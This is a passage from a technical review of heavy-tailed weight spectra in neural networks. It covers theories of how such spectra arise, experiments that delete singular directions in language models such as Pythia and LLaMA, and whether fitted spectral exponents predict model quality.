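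The theory therefore predicts a low-rank matrix, a bulk deformed by the threshold, and outliers that correspond to learned features. When the target had low rank, the spectrum split into two bulks as the amount of data increased. When the target followed a power law, the head recovered the target's directions in order of strength. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained the model with Adam, and the results matched the theory. With γ = 0.75 and 400 dimensions, the spectrum developed a heavy tail at 400,000 examples.

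The model explains how a power law in the task produces one in the weights, but it assumes that the task has one. Boncoraglio and colleagues argue that the variety of spectra in real attention layers would reflect differences between tasks, rather than between optimizers or architectures. This doesn't fit well with the comparisons of Muon and Adam, which produce different spectra on the same task. The theory describes the global minimum of the loss, but large models may stop training far from it.

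Its prediction of exact zeros is also hard to check in real heads. In most GPT-2 small heads, the 64 nonzero eigenvalues are well away from zero. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because the formula holds only if the head has at least as many dimensions as there are directions that survive the threshold. If more than 64 would survive, a 64-dimensional head would use all of its dimensions and have no extra zeros.

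### Noise that multiplies

Random multiplication can create power laws even when the data and the task contain none. Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that if a number x changes at each step to ax + b, where the multiplier a is random, x can settle into a distribution with a power-law tail even if it shrinks in most steps. If b is positive, the chance that x exceeds a large value X falls as X^(−m), where m is the positive power for which the average of a^m is 1.

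For example, suppose a is 2 with probability 0.2 and 1/2 with probability 0.8. The average of a² is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, so m = 2, and for large X, values above X become four times rarer each time X doubles. Most steps halve x, but an occasional run of doublings makes it very large.

Gradient descent has the same form. For a model with one weight w, an input x and a label y, a step on the squared error ½(wx − y)² with learning rate η gives

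new w = (1 − ηx²)w + ηxy.

The multiplier 1 − ηx² changes with each example. Averaging over a large batch makes it steadier, so smaller batches should produce heavier tails. Martin and Mahoney observed this in a small version of AlexNet, where cutting the batch size from 500 to 2 changed the spectra of the dense layers from nearly random to heavy-tailed and raised accuracy on new images. But smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

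The main objection to this explanation is that Kesten's process makes individual weights heavy-tailed, whereas trained weights look Gaussian or, according to Martin and Hinrichs, close to a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially. Heavy-tailed weights would also keep the spectrum heavy-tailed after shuffling, but when Martin shuffled the entries of a trained layer, the bulk of the spectrum followed the Marchenko–Pastur law.

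Hodgkinson and colleagues add that the Kesten effect, in the form studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. A similar process acting on singular values instead of matrix entries would avoid the objection, but they list deriving it as an open problem.

### Eigenvalues that repel less

Hodgkinson and colleagues' own explanation starts from eigenvalue repulsion, the tendency of a random matrix's eigenvalues to be spaced apart. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries p and q and off-diagonal entry r has eigenvalues that differ by √((p − q)² + 4r²), so they are equal only if p = q and r = 0. In a diagonal matrix, r is always zero, so p = q is enough. Nearly equal eigenvalues are therefore more common in diagonal matrices than in matrices without structure.

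More generally, structure limits where the eigenvectors can point, which weakens the repulsion between eigenvalues. In an ordinary random matrix, the probability density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for every pair. Hodgkinson and colleagues raise each factor to the power κ/N, where N is the number of eigenvalues. A small κ corresponds to a high temperature in physics, where heat overwhelms the repulsion between particles.

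They estimated κ for matrices with n × n blocks of size m × m. Such matrices arise when researchers compare the behavior of a network with m outputs on n examples.

| Structure | κ | Value for m = 10, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0 | 0 |
| Separate blocks along the diagonal | (m − 1) · mn/(mn − 1) | about 9 |
| Eigenvectors that combine an output pattern and an example pattern | n/m + m/n | about 100 |
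| No structure | mn | 10,000 |

If κ goes to infinity as the matrix grows, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. If κ stays finite, the spectrum approaches what is called the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has no upper edge and spreads further as κ falls. The matrix's entries don't need heavy tails, which removes the main objection to Kesten's mechanism.

For weight matrices, Hodgkinson and colleagues derive the distribution in a simplified setting, a final layer fitted by regularized regression to features that already have this structure. They describe the resulting tail as a power law with an exponential cut-off. A change of variables in their formulas shows its shape at large λ:

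ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(b−1) e^(−cλ), with b = κ/(2g) + κ/2,

where c is a positive constant and g, between 0 and 1, is the model's aspect ratio. This is the tail of a gamma distribution, the curve that fits averaged QK spectra in several model families. Because b is positive, the power-law factor never falls faster than 1/λ. The steep decay comes from the exponential, so a tail with α between 2 and 6 could appear only as an approximation over a short range.

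Hodgkinson and colleagues also matched the model to the small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. With g = 0.3255, they matched the three most heavy-tailed spectra using κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001, which correspond to b of about 11, 3.9 and 0.002. At κ = 0.001, the density is almost exactly 1/λ up to the cut-off, as in a spectrum that decays exponentially with rank.

Hodgkinson and colleagues chose κ to fit the spectra and did not measure it from the structure of the trained network. A stronger test would be to estimate κ from the eigenvectors and check whether it predicts the spectrum. Another test is the spacing of neighboring eigenvalues. With 1,000 eigenvalues and κ = 1.9, the repulsion term has an exponent of 0.0019 instead of 1, so the eigenvalues should be scattered almost like independent draws. Yet Thamm, Staats and Rosenow found that the singular values of trained image classifiers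 are as evenly spaced as those of a random matrix. The distribution may therefore describe the overall shape of a spectrum even if weakened repulsion is not its cause. Hodgkinson and colleagues present it as an approximation and say it is premature to link κ to how well a model generalizes.

### The phases of HTSR

Martin and Mahoney's HTSR starts from the changes that training makes to a spectrum. They model a weight matrix as a random part plus a learned part and describe "5+1" phases, with the learned part growing from one to the next:

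| Phase | Spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Follows the Marchenko–Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues just past the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers, separate from the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The edge dissolves into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | A power-law tail with no visible edge |
| Rank-collapse | A few huge eigenvalues, while most of the rest vanish |

The last phase, the "+1", is a sign of too much regularization. Martin and Mahoney produced it with extreme penalties on the size of the weights. In the heavy-tailed phase, they model the learned part as a random matrix with heavy-tailed entries, although the real entries are not heavy-tailed. They justify this by analogy with physical systems whose parts have become strongly correlated.

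The phases classify spectra but do not explain how training moves a matrix from one phase to the next. The solvable models provide a mechanism for simple networks. Defilippis and colleagues use several of the same phase names, and in their theory the phase depends on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay. Strong weight decay also causes rank collapse in this theory, as does too little data.

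### Why α = 2 might be special

As part of HTSR, Martin and Hinrichs also claim that a layer has learned ideally when its density exponent α is 2, whatever the data, architecture or training method. They developed SETOL, a "semi-empirical theory of learning", to explain this. In SETOL, a model's accuracy is a product of layer qualities. They compute a layer's quality by treating its trained matrix as a teacher and averaging over student matrices that could reproduce its outputs. After several approximations borrowed from statistical physics, the quality depends only on the layer's spectrum.

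SETOL also requires that, after the eigenvalues are rescaled to have a mean of 1, the leading eigenvalues that carry the learning have a product of 1. For 1,024 eigenvalues with α exactly 2, λ_k is proportional to 1/k and the rescaled values are about 136/k. The product of the largest ones falls to 1 at around rank 367, where the eigenvalue is 0.37. The power law continues to rank 1,024, so the power-law tail and the product condition select different sets of important directions even though α is exactly 2. They agree when the tail starts at about 0.37 times the mean eigenvalue. Martin says that why the two should agree in trained networks is still an open question.

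In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin gives two further arguments for α = 2. One compares the energy at different scales. The energy between λ and 10λ is the integral of λρ(λ) over that range, and if α = 2, it is the same for every such band. If α = 3, each band holds a tenth as much energy as the one below it, and if α = 1.5, 3.2 times as much. Physicists use a similar calculation, renormalization, to find points at which a system looks the same at every scale.

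The other argument is that when α is below 2, a few huge eigenvalues dominate the average, so it can differ greatly from one training run to another, however large the matrix is. Martin identifies this with overfitting. One could test the idea by training several copies of a model on different samples of the same data and checking whether the total energy varies more in layers with α below 2.

These arguments show that something changes at α = 2, but not that the loss is lowest there. Martin similarly calls the optimum at 2 an empirical claim that the arguments support. The evidence includes a three-layer network trained for a very long time on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits. The network's average α approached 2 as test accuracy improved, and fell below 2 after accuracy had started to drop.

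For language models, finding α near 2 would not distinguish HTSR from inheritance, because Zipf's law also gives an exponent of about 2. Training on data with a different exponent could. HTSR predicts that α in the best-trained layers would still approach 2, while simple inheritance predicts that α would follow the data's exponent.

### Differences between matrix types

The query, key and value matrices of a block multiply the same input vectors, yet in LLaMA-2 the square query matrices have much steeper spectra than the square value matrices. Something besides the input data must therefore shape the spectra, perhaps the output gradient G in Huang and colleagues' derivation. The solvable attention model suggests that query and key spectra are steep because choosing which tokens to attend to may require only a few directions. It doesn't include a value matrix, so it makes no prediction about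 value spectra.

Inheritance fits the MLP matrices better. Their tails form very early in training, when a model is learning basic statistics such as word frequencies, while the attention heads in *Diffract* developed outliers and narrow peaks later. The solvable models predict a growing number of outliers, and separate bulks for low-rank targets, which matches the attention heads well but only qualitatively. For a power-law target, they predict that a smooth heavy tail eventually replaces the outliers, which did not happen in those heads.

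The gamma-shaped QK spectra fit the high-temperature model best. Because that model allows a different κ for each type of matrix, it doesn't predict which matrices should be steep. Optimization noise has a similar problem, since all the matrices in a model learn from the same batches. Noise explains their differences only if the random multipliers differ between matrices, and nobody has measured whether they do.

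HTSR can place each type of matrix in a phase. Pythia's output matrices look nearly random, its query-key-value matrices have spikes, and its MLP matrices have heavy tails. But HTSR also predicts that well-trained layers of every kind approach α = 2, which implies that Pythia's output matrices are undertrained. If output matrices can instead be well trained and still look random, α = 2 is not a universal target. Training Pythia-like models for much longer and checking whether the output matrices leave the random baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

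## What happens when parts of the spectrum are removed

Researchers can test which singular directions a model relies on by setting the chosen singular values of a weight matrix to zero, rebuilding the matrix, and measuring how far performance falls. The drop is hard to interpret without a control. A control that deletes the same number of directions can be a much milder edit than the one it is meant to match, because ten small singular values hold much less energy than ten large ones.

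### Deleting a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410M into ten equal groups by rank. For one type of matrix at a time, such as the query matrices, they deleted one group from every block at once and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity considerably for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did less damage. The output matrices were less sensitive overall, which fits their random-looking spectra. In the MLP up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a tenth from the middle. Each group has the same number of singular values. Matching the groups by energy instead would only strengthen this result, because the smallest tenth holds the least energy.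 In an untrained matrix with an MLP's 4:1 shape, it holds about 3% of the energy.

These are mostly the parts of the spectrum that depart from the random baseline and whose singular directions overlap with the layer's real inputs. The overlap is a direction's largest cosine with any principal component of those inputs, so aligning with a weak component counts as much as aligning with a strong one. A high overlap therefore shows that training has aligned the direction with the data, but it doesn't show that a large share of the input lies along it. In block 10 of Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values overlapped with the inputs after 1,000 training steps in every type of matrix, while those with the smallest singular values in the down-projection did so only late in training.

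As in attention heads, a direction with a small gain can matter if the input along it is large. Staats and colleagues point out that training can create such directions more easily in rectangular matrices, where every gain starts well above zero and training can reduce one without bringing it to zero. The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a linear random-matrix model of how directions with small gains can carry more information than those with larger gains.

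The team also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about short passages, and deleted singular values either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the largest tenth brought accuracy close to guessing in both cases. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars of five runs, but deleting it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. An early 2025 draft concluded that fine-tuning refines a model mainly through directions with small singular values. The abstract of the NeurIPS version claims only that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten.

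Whether small singular values are removed before or after fine-tuning may explain why some researchers found them essential and others found that removing them helped. But the effect of order doesn't show that fine-tuning stores its results in the directions with small singular values, because fine-tuning also has a chance to repair damage done before it. Briefly fine-tuning the damaged model again would help separate the two explanations. The draft also warned that pruning an aligned model might remove its alignment, but the experiment tested only question answering.

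### Outliers against the bulk

Dewage and colleagues compared the effects of deleting outliers and bulk singular values from whole attention matrices. In one experiment they deleted every singular value above their outlier threshold. In others they deleted randomly chosen values below it, equal in number to 75% or 100% of the outliers. They tested the models on HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending to a short description), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and PIQA (choosing how to do an everyday physical task). Random guessing scores about 25% on the first two and 50% on PIQA.

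The paper doesn't report how much energy the bulk deletions remove, but this can be estimated from its averages. In LLaMA-1-7B, for example, the average query matrix has 1,509 outliers, and the other 2,587 singular values hold 11.3% of the energy. Deleting 1,132 of these at random (75% of the outlier count) removes about 5% of the matrix's energy. The table gives the range across the matrices in each experiment.

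| Model and matrices | Deleted | Energy removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all attention | All 112,458 outliers | 44–88% | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-1-7B, all attention | 139,423 bulk values | about 5–8% | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention | 139,754 bulk values | about 5–8% | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
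| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention | 186,273 bulk values | about 7–11% | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, output | 47,676 bulk values | about 8% | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 7,013 bulk values | about 15% | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Deleting the outliers reduced Mistral-7B almost to guessing on all three tests, while deleting a larger number of bulk values barely harmed LLaMA-1-7B on HellaSwag and PIQA. But deleting the outliers removed around ten times as much of the energy in most of the matrices. The threshold classifies about a third of the singular values as outliers even in a random square matrix, so the deletion removed roughly the largest third of the singular values in most matrices. A model that loses most of the energy in every attention matrix can be expected to fail, and the result doesn't show that the outliers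 are special for any other reason.

Deleting bulk values could not remove as much energy as deleting the outliers, because the whole bulk of Mistral's average query matrix holds only 12.5% of its energy. Deleting only enough outliers to remove 5–8% of the energy would make the comparison fairer. The contrast is also weaker because Dewage and colleagues never tested both deletions on the same model and did not average over several random choices of bulk values, which they acknowledge a fuller study would do.

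Deleting bulk values reveals more about the bulk itself. LLaMA-1-7B lost 6 points on MMLU, more than half of its original 10.2-point margin over guessing. LLaMA-2-7B lost 62% of its margin when the number of deleted bulk values equalled the outlier count. On HellaSwag, LLaMA-1-7B lost just over 1% of its margin. Dewage and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge rely on information spread more widely through the spectrum, and they describe the outliers as the dominant part of the learned structure, but not all of it.

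The last row of the table is the strangest. The 7,013 deleted values are a fifth of all the singular values in LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, and the bulk of these matrices holds more than half of their energy. Even so, the deletion removed only about twice as much energy as the one in the output matrices. MMLU fell by 40.6 points, compared with 5.4 for the output matrices, while PIQA fell by only 3.3 points.

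The model's MMLU score may have dropped because it could no longer connect the answer letters to the options, rather than because it lost knowledge. In the usual evaluation setup, a model answers MMLU by choosing a letter, while HellaSwag and PIQA compare the probabilities of the written-out answers. A model that couldn't use the letters would score at chance on MMLU whatever it knew. The model's scores were between 24% and 27% in all four groups of subjects, close to the 25% expected by chance, which fits a general failure of this kind. Scoring MMLU by the text of the answers would test this explanation.

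Adjusting for the number of weights removed can also mislead when comparing types of matrix. Dewage and colleagues zeroed individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero in LLaMA-3-8B. Zeroing 234,239 weights in the key matrices lowered the MMLU score by 21.8 points, and zeroing 883,337 in the query matrices lowered it by 17.2, so the drop per weight was nearly five times as large for the key matrices. They conclude that the key matrices are the most critical per parameter. But LLaMA-3-8B shares each key head among four query heads, so changing one key weight affects four times as many attention scores, which could account for most of the difference.

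### Deleting the top 1% of directions

Shihab and colleagues made a much smaller cut and used stronger controls. In each head of the selected layers, they deleted the top 1% of active directions, rounded up, from the query slice and from the key slice, which means two directions from a slice with 128 active directions. The deleted directions held 31% to 41% of the energy, depending on the model. The team chose the layers before running any tests, but it preferred layers with steep spectra, where this kind of deletion is most likely to do harm.

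The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini on five benchmarks of mathematics, science questions, reading comprehension and other multi-step problems. Across the 20 model-benchmark pairs, the edited models kept between 42% and 89% of their original scores. Both extremes came from Phi-3-Mini, the only instruction-tuned model of the four. The other three kept between 46% and 86%.

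The damage also grew smoothly with the size of the edit. Llama scored 57.8% on the GSM8K math problems before any edits. Scaling the top directions to 75%, 50% and 25% of their original gain lowered the score by 3.9, 11.0 and 19.2 points, and deleting them lowered it by 25.1.

Each control keeps some property of the deletion and changes another. The table gives Llama's average drop in score across the five benchmarks, from an original score of 57.9.

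| Edit | What it does | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top deletion | Removes the top 1% of active directions | 22.8 |
| Spectrum-matched random | Leaves the top directions in place and subtracts a random matrix with the same singular values as the deleted part | 3.1 |
| Direction transplant | Removes the top directions and puts their energy back along random ones | 7.0 |
| Activation-matched | Adds a random change outside the top directions, scaled to give activations and attention scores of the same overall size as the deletion | 3.5 |
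| Lowest active directions | Removes the same number of directions from the bottom | 0.6 |

The main control is spectrum-matched. Each random change has the same rank, energy and largest gain as the deleted part, so these properties can't explain a difference in damage. In all 20 pairs, the top deletion did more damage than the average of five such random changes, by 3.5 to 30.3 points. The difference was statistically significant in all but two pairs, Mistral on MMLU and Phi on science questions, where it was about 4 points.

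Two changes to the weights with the same energy can have different effects on the activations. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream captures, on average, 1/4,096 of the squared length of an input. If a learned direction captured 1%, deleting it would change the output about 41 times as much, in squared terms, as a random change with the same gain. The control also adds energy to the weights, because a random matrix barely overlaps with them, whereas the deletion lowers their energy by more than a third. The experiment therefore shows that the learned directions matter more than random ones of the same strength, but part of the reason may be that more of the input lies along them.

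The activation-matched control was meant to deal with this, but it matches the overall size of the activations after the edit, not how far the edit moved them. Two edits can leave activations the same size even if one changed them slightly and the other drastically.

The transplant result is harder to explain. The transplant did more damage than the spectrum-matched control, which Shihab and colleagues take as evidence that the orientation of the learned directions matters. But the transplant removes the same directions as the top deletion and then adds random ones. If losing those directions caused the damage, the transplant should be about as harmful as the deletion, but it did less than a third as much damage. The deletion's damage could instead come from the lost energy, which the transplant restores. Yet when the team restored the energy by scaling up all the remaining directions, Llama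 lost 25.9 points on GSM8K, slightly more than without the rescaling. These results are hard to reconcile, so the transplant needs replicating before it can support either explanation.

The exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The MMLU loss from the query-key deletion in Llama is 26.9 points in one of the paper's tables and 13.8 in another, for what appears to be the same edit. The tables agree on GSM8K and on the science questions.

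Each large direction was clearly far more important for GSM8K than each small one. In Llama's nine selected layers, the top deletion removed about 720 directions. Deleting the bottom half of every query and key slice in those layers removed about 23,000, and the GSM8K score didn't fall (57.8% before, 57.9% after). These results are compatible with the MMLU losses that Dewage and colleagues found, because they deleted values at random from the whole bulk, did so in all four types of attention matrix in all 32 layers, and used a different test.

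The effect extended beyond attention scores. Deleting the top 1% of the value and output directions lowered Llama's performance by 11.6 points on average, and doing the same in the MLPs lowered it by 15.3. Deleting the top directions of all three groups at once lowered it by 27.4 points, far less than the sum of the separate losses.

Shihab and colleagues limit their claims to the models, layers and tasks they tested, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. They don't claim that these tasks need only the top directions. Their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not the choice of random directions, because they used only five fixed sets of those. They also say the deletion affects more than reasoning. The query-key deletion barely changed Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text and lowered its score on a test of following instructions by only 3.5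 points, but it lowered its score on a test of tracking which person or thing a word refers to by 11.8 points. Measuring only perplexity, as Staats and colleagues did for Pythia, would have missed most of the damage.

### Changes of equal length

A cleaner control is to compare changes that move the model's internal state by the same distance. Weilun Xu (2026) did this in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* for the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. No later layer can mask or correct a change to this matrix.

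Xu took the 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values. In each document, Xu replaced the hidden state's component along these directions with its average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, the changes along these directions moved the logits less than the random ones did, as the small singular values imply, but they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

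The reason is that the two measures weight tokens differently. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each, and a change raises the first logit by ε and lowers the second by ε. The squared distance that the logits move is 2ε². The change in the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

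½ × (½ × ε² + ½ × ε²) = ε²/2.

The same change to two very unlikely tokens also moves the logits by 2ε² but has almost no effect on the prediction. For a single direction with gain σ, the change in the logits and the effect on the prediction are both proportional to σ², so their ratio depends on how much the likely tokens differ along that direction, not on σ. Xu found that the directions with the smallest σ carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

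The effect varied widely between documents. The prediction changed more than it did under the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Across most of the spectrum, the effect per unit of logit movement stayed within a factor of two of the effect of the random changes, and it rose sharply only in the last few groups.

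This matters for compression, which usually keeps the directions with the largest singular values. Xu found that truncating the unembedding this way changed the logits less than dropping randomly chosen directions, but raised the loss more. This result may not carry over to the matrices inside a block. The softmax acts directly on the unembedding's output and gives most of the vocabulary almost no probability, while the output of a query matrix or an MLP goes through many more layers. The result does agree with the Pythia experiments in one respect, since the unembedding is a very tall matrix and the matrices in which Staats and colleagues found important directions with small singular values were also rectangular.

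### Damage and function

Deletion experiments show that a model, as trained, depends on certain directions. They do not show that those directions perform the task that suffers, because deleting them can harm the task for several other reasons.

One explanation for the damage is that later layers adapt to whatever they receive. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the partly frozen one fell to chance. The frozen layers had learned nothing, so the deletion can't have removed anything learned from them. Instead, the later layers had adapted to those particular random weights and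 failed when the weights changed. By the same logic, the damage from deleting bulk values in LLaMA doesn't prove that training stored anything in the bulk.

Deletion also creates activations that did not occur in training. If a direction normally contributes a large, nearly constant amount, setting its gain to zero removes that constant and shifts the inputs to everything downstream, even though the direction may have supplied only a fixed offset. Xu's method avoids this problem by substituting the average, which removes only what differs between documents. None of the other experiments used this method.

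Damage is also hard to attribute to individual layers. When Shihab and colleagues edited Llama one layer at a time, editing layer 20 alone lowered the GSM8K score by 21.2 points. The nine single-layer losses added up to 99.5 points, more than the model's whole score, but editing all nine layers together lowered it by 34.3. A layer's loss when edited alone therefore does not measure its share of the computation. It can also understate the layer's role, because a direction can be useful and still be safe to delete if another layer does the same work.

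Shihab and colleagues compared a model's behavior on 400 examples before and after the deletion. Afterward, the affected heads spread their attention more widely, and their attention to the tokens that mattered for the question fell by 18 percentage points. Annotators who didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer sorted the errors by type. The share of answers that attached a value to the wrong person or quantity rose from 12% to 33%, while simple arithmetic errors rose from 20% to 24%. This suggests that the deleted directions help a model retrieve the right value for each name.

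The share of answers with no error fell from 40% to 8%, and a model that has lost that much accuracy may mix up names and values whatever caused the loss. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to another edit that lowers accuracy equally, such as a larger random change, to show whether these errors are typical of damaged models. Shihab and colleagues call the chain from attention to errors descriptive because they didn't vary its steps separately.

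To test function directly, researchers could disrupt the whole head, restore only the contribution of the top directions, and check whether the model again attaches the right values to the right names but still fails at whatever else the head does.

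## Whether the fitted exponent predicts model quality

Testing a model by deleting directions requires running the model for each edit. HTSR offers a test that takes less compute and uses only the weights. According to HTSR, the smaller a layer's density exponent α, down to about 2, the better training has gone. Such a test would help anyone who has a model's weights but not its training data, as is usual with open models.

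### Early comparisons between models

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) compares more than 50 image classifiers from 15 architectures, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. It scores each model by its weighted α, the average over layers of α·log₁₀ λ_max, where λ_max is the layer's largest eigenvalue. Within each architecture, models with a lower weighted α tended to have higher reported accuracy.

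Multiplying α by log λ_max makes the metric partly a measure of weight size. When α is close to 1, a single eigenvalue holds nearly all the energy, and Martin and Mahoney derived that α·log λ_max is roughly the logarithm of that energy. They found that the relation also holds approximately in real layers. A correlation between weighted α and accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the exponent itself.

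*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* extended the comparison to hundreds of models. The table gives the R² between reported test error and each of three layer-averaged measures for the paper's main series of image classifiers.

| Series | Models | Log energy | Log λ_max | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
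| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Weighted α did best in the two ResNet series, and the largest eigenvalue alone did best in the other two. The models in a series differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are usually more accurate, so any measure that changes steadily with depth will do well. In the ResNet and DenseNet series, all three measures ranked the models perfectly.

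The paper found that the plain average of α was less useful for ranking good models, but better than weight size for distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Its language-model comparison covered OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2. Larger GPT-2 models predict text better, but the average exponents of the three larger ones don't follow the order of their sizes.

Accuracy can also be predicted from weights without a power law. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) used simple weight statistics to rank a collection of 120,000 small convolutional networks by accuracy, with an R² above 0.98.

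### A wider test on language models

*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) compares 28 measures by how well each ranked a set of models. The study covered 360 translation transformers, trained with varying amounts of data, model sizes and training settings, and 51 published models from eight families.

Most established measures predict the generalization gap, which is test error minus training error. That works for image classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly, but language models don't fit theirs that closely. A model with 20% training error and a 10-point gap has a lower test error than one with 30% training error and a 5-point gap, so choosing the smaller gap picks the worse model. Yang and colleagues found that gap-based measures predicted gaps well, but none predicted test error satisfactorily.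 Measures of spectral shape did better than measures of weight size.

They also fitted exponential and truncated power-law curves, and found the truncated form more robust for poorly trained models. They warn that estimates of α can be unstable, and that no measure computed without data can be expected to track test error in every setting. They also warn of Simpson's paradox, where a measure shows one trend within each group of models and the opposite trend when the groups are pooled.

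### Spectral signatures

Zhang and colleagues use the exponent for a different problem, identifying which model another was built from. For each of the seven types of matrix in a standard open model, they list the Hill estimate of α layer by layer. To compare two models, they compute the rank correlation between the two lists for each type and average the seven results.

The signature survives post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, so Llama 3.1 and its derivative Tulu 3 share a Hill α of about 2.85. In a test with 128 models derived from eight base models, the method matched 126 to the correct base.

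A high similarity doesn't prove common descent, however. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B score 0.92, although Meta trained them separately. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE scores 0.91 with Qwen2.5-14B, 0.30 with Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 with Llama-2-13B. These scores point to Qwen2.5 more than to the other two models, but the 0.91 alone doesn't establish that Pangu was derived from it.

Zhang and colleagues then used the signatures to estimate benchmark scores for 499 open models. In each of 100 trials, they split the models at random into two halves. For each model in one half, they averaged the scores of the three models in the other half with the most similar signatures, giving more weight to closer matches. The average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, 2.27 on ARC (school science questions), 2.99 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 3.25 on HellaSwag. A competing method that runs each model on a set of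 prompts was more accurate on ARC and TruthfulQA, less accurate on the other two, and about eight times slower.

These estimates don't test whether a smaller α is better, because the method ignores the size of α and compares only how it varies across layers in different models. It would work equally well if a larger α were better, or if α were unrelated to quality but differed between model families. Many of the 499 models share a base model, and a random split usually leaves some of a model's relatives in the other half, so the method can predict a model's score by copying a relative's. Holding out whole families would show how accurate the predictions are without relatives.

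The paper does include a check within families, using fine-tuned models that score more than 5 points above their base. The predicted and true rankings were significantly correlated in every case but one of the eight, MMLU in the Llama-2-13B family (p = 0.83). The paper reports p-values, which don't show how strong the other correlations were. Fine-tuned models can also closely resemble each other, since models with similar post-training form their own clusters.

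Two other results suggest that the signature identifies a model better than it measures its quality. Adding random noise as large as the weights left the signature's similarity to the original at about 0.97, although a model damaged that much would probably perform badly. In a training run that Zhang and colleagues followed, the signature settled after about 16,000 steps, so later learning left little trace in it. *Diffract* similarly found that extra training made models much better at mathematics but barely changed their spectra.

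### A score from the last layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, looked for a statistical reason why spectra should predict quality. They treat a network's last weight matrix W as a linear regression that turns the features computed by earlier layers into the answers. Their score is a free energy, the negative logarithm of how probable the training answers are, given those features, if the last layer's weights are random. For a matrix with m outputs, it is

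F = (r/2m) Σ λᵢ − (1/2m) Σ ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/r),

where the λᵢ are the m eigenvalues of WᵀW and r is the strength of the penalty on large weights. A lower score is better. The first term rises if the layer needs large weights to get the right answers from the features. The second rises if the weights are very small, which means that the features are strong enough to fit almost any set of answers.

If r is set to the value that minimizes F, which is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue, the score simplifies to

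F = 1.42 + ½ ln(arithmetic mean of the λᵢ / geometric mean of the λᵢ).

For the 2×2 matrix with singular values 10 and 5, the eigenvalues are 100 and 25. Their arithmetic mean is 62.5 and their geometric mean is 50, so the second term is ½ ln 1.25, or 0.11. This term is zero only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

With this choice of r, flat spectra therefore get better scores, which is hard to reconcile with HTSR. For 1,024 eigenvalues that follow an exact power law, the second term is 0.09 at α = 3 and 0.51 at α = 2. It is 0.50 for a square random matrix of the same size, so α = 2, the ideal exponent under HTSR, does no better than a random matrix.

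Wilson and colleagues connect the score to heavy tails through the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distribution, in which the parameter κ controls how strongly eigenvalues repel each other. They prove that there is a best ratio of κ to β, the rate at which the tail dies off, and that once a model reaches this ratio, a larger κ improves the score. At this ratio, β grows in proportion to κ, so the average eigenvalue stays the same while the distribution narrows towards the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. The last layers of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B followed this path during training. Wilson and colleagues describe a larger κ as a heavier tail, which is true when β is fixed but not along this path. The theorem and the Pythia results therefore support a link between the spectrum and quality, but not the rule that heavier tails are better.

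The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The model minimizes squared error and fits its training answers exactly.
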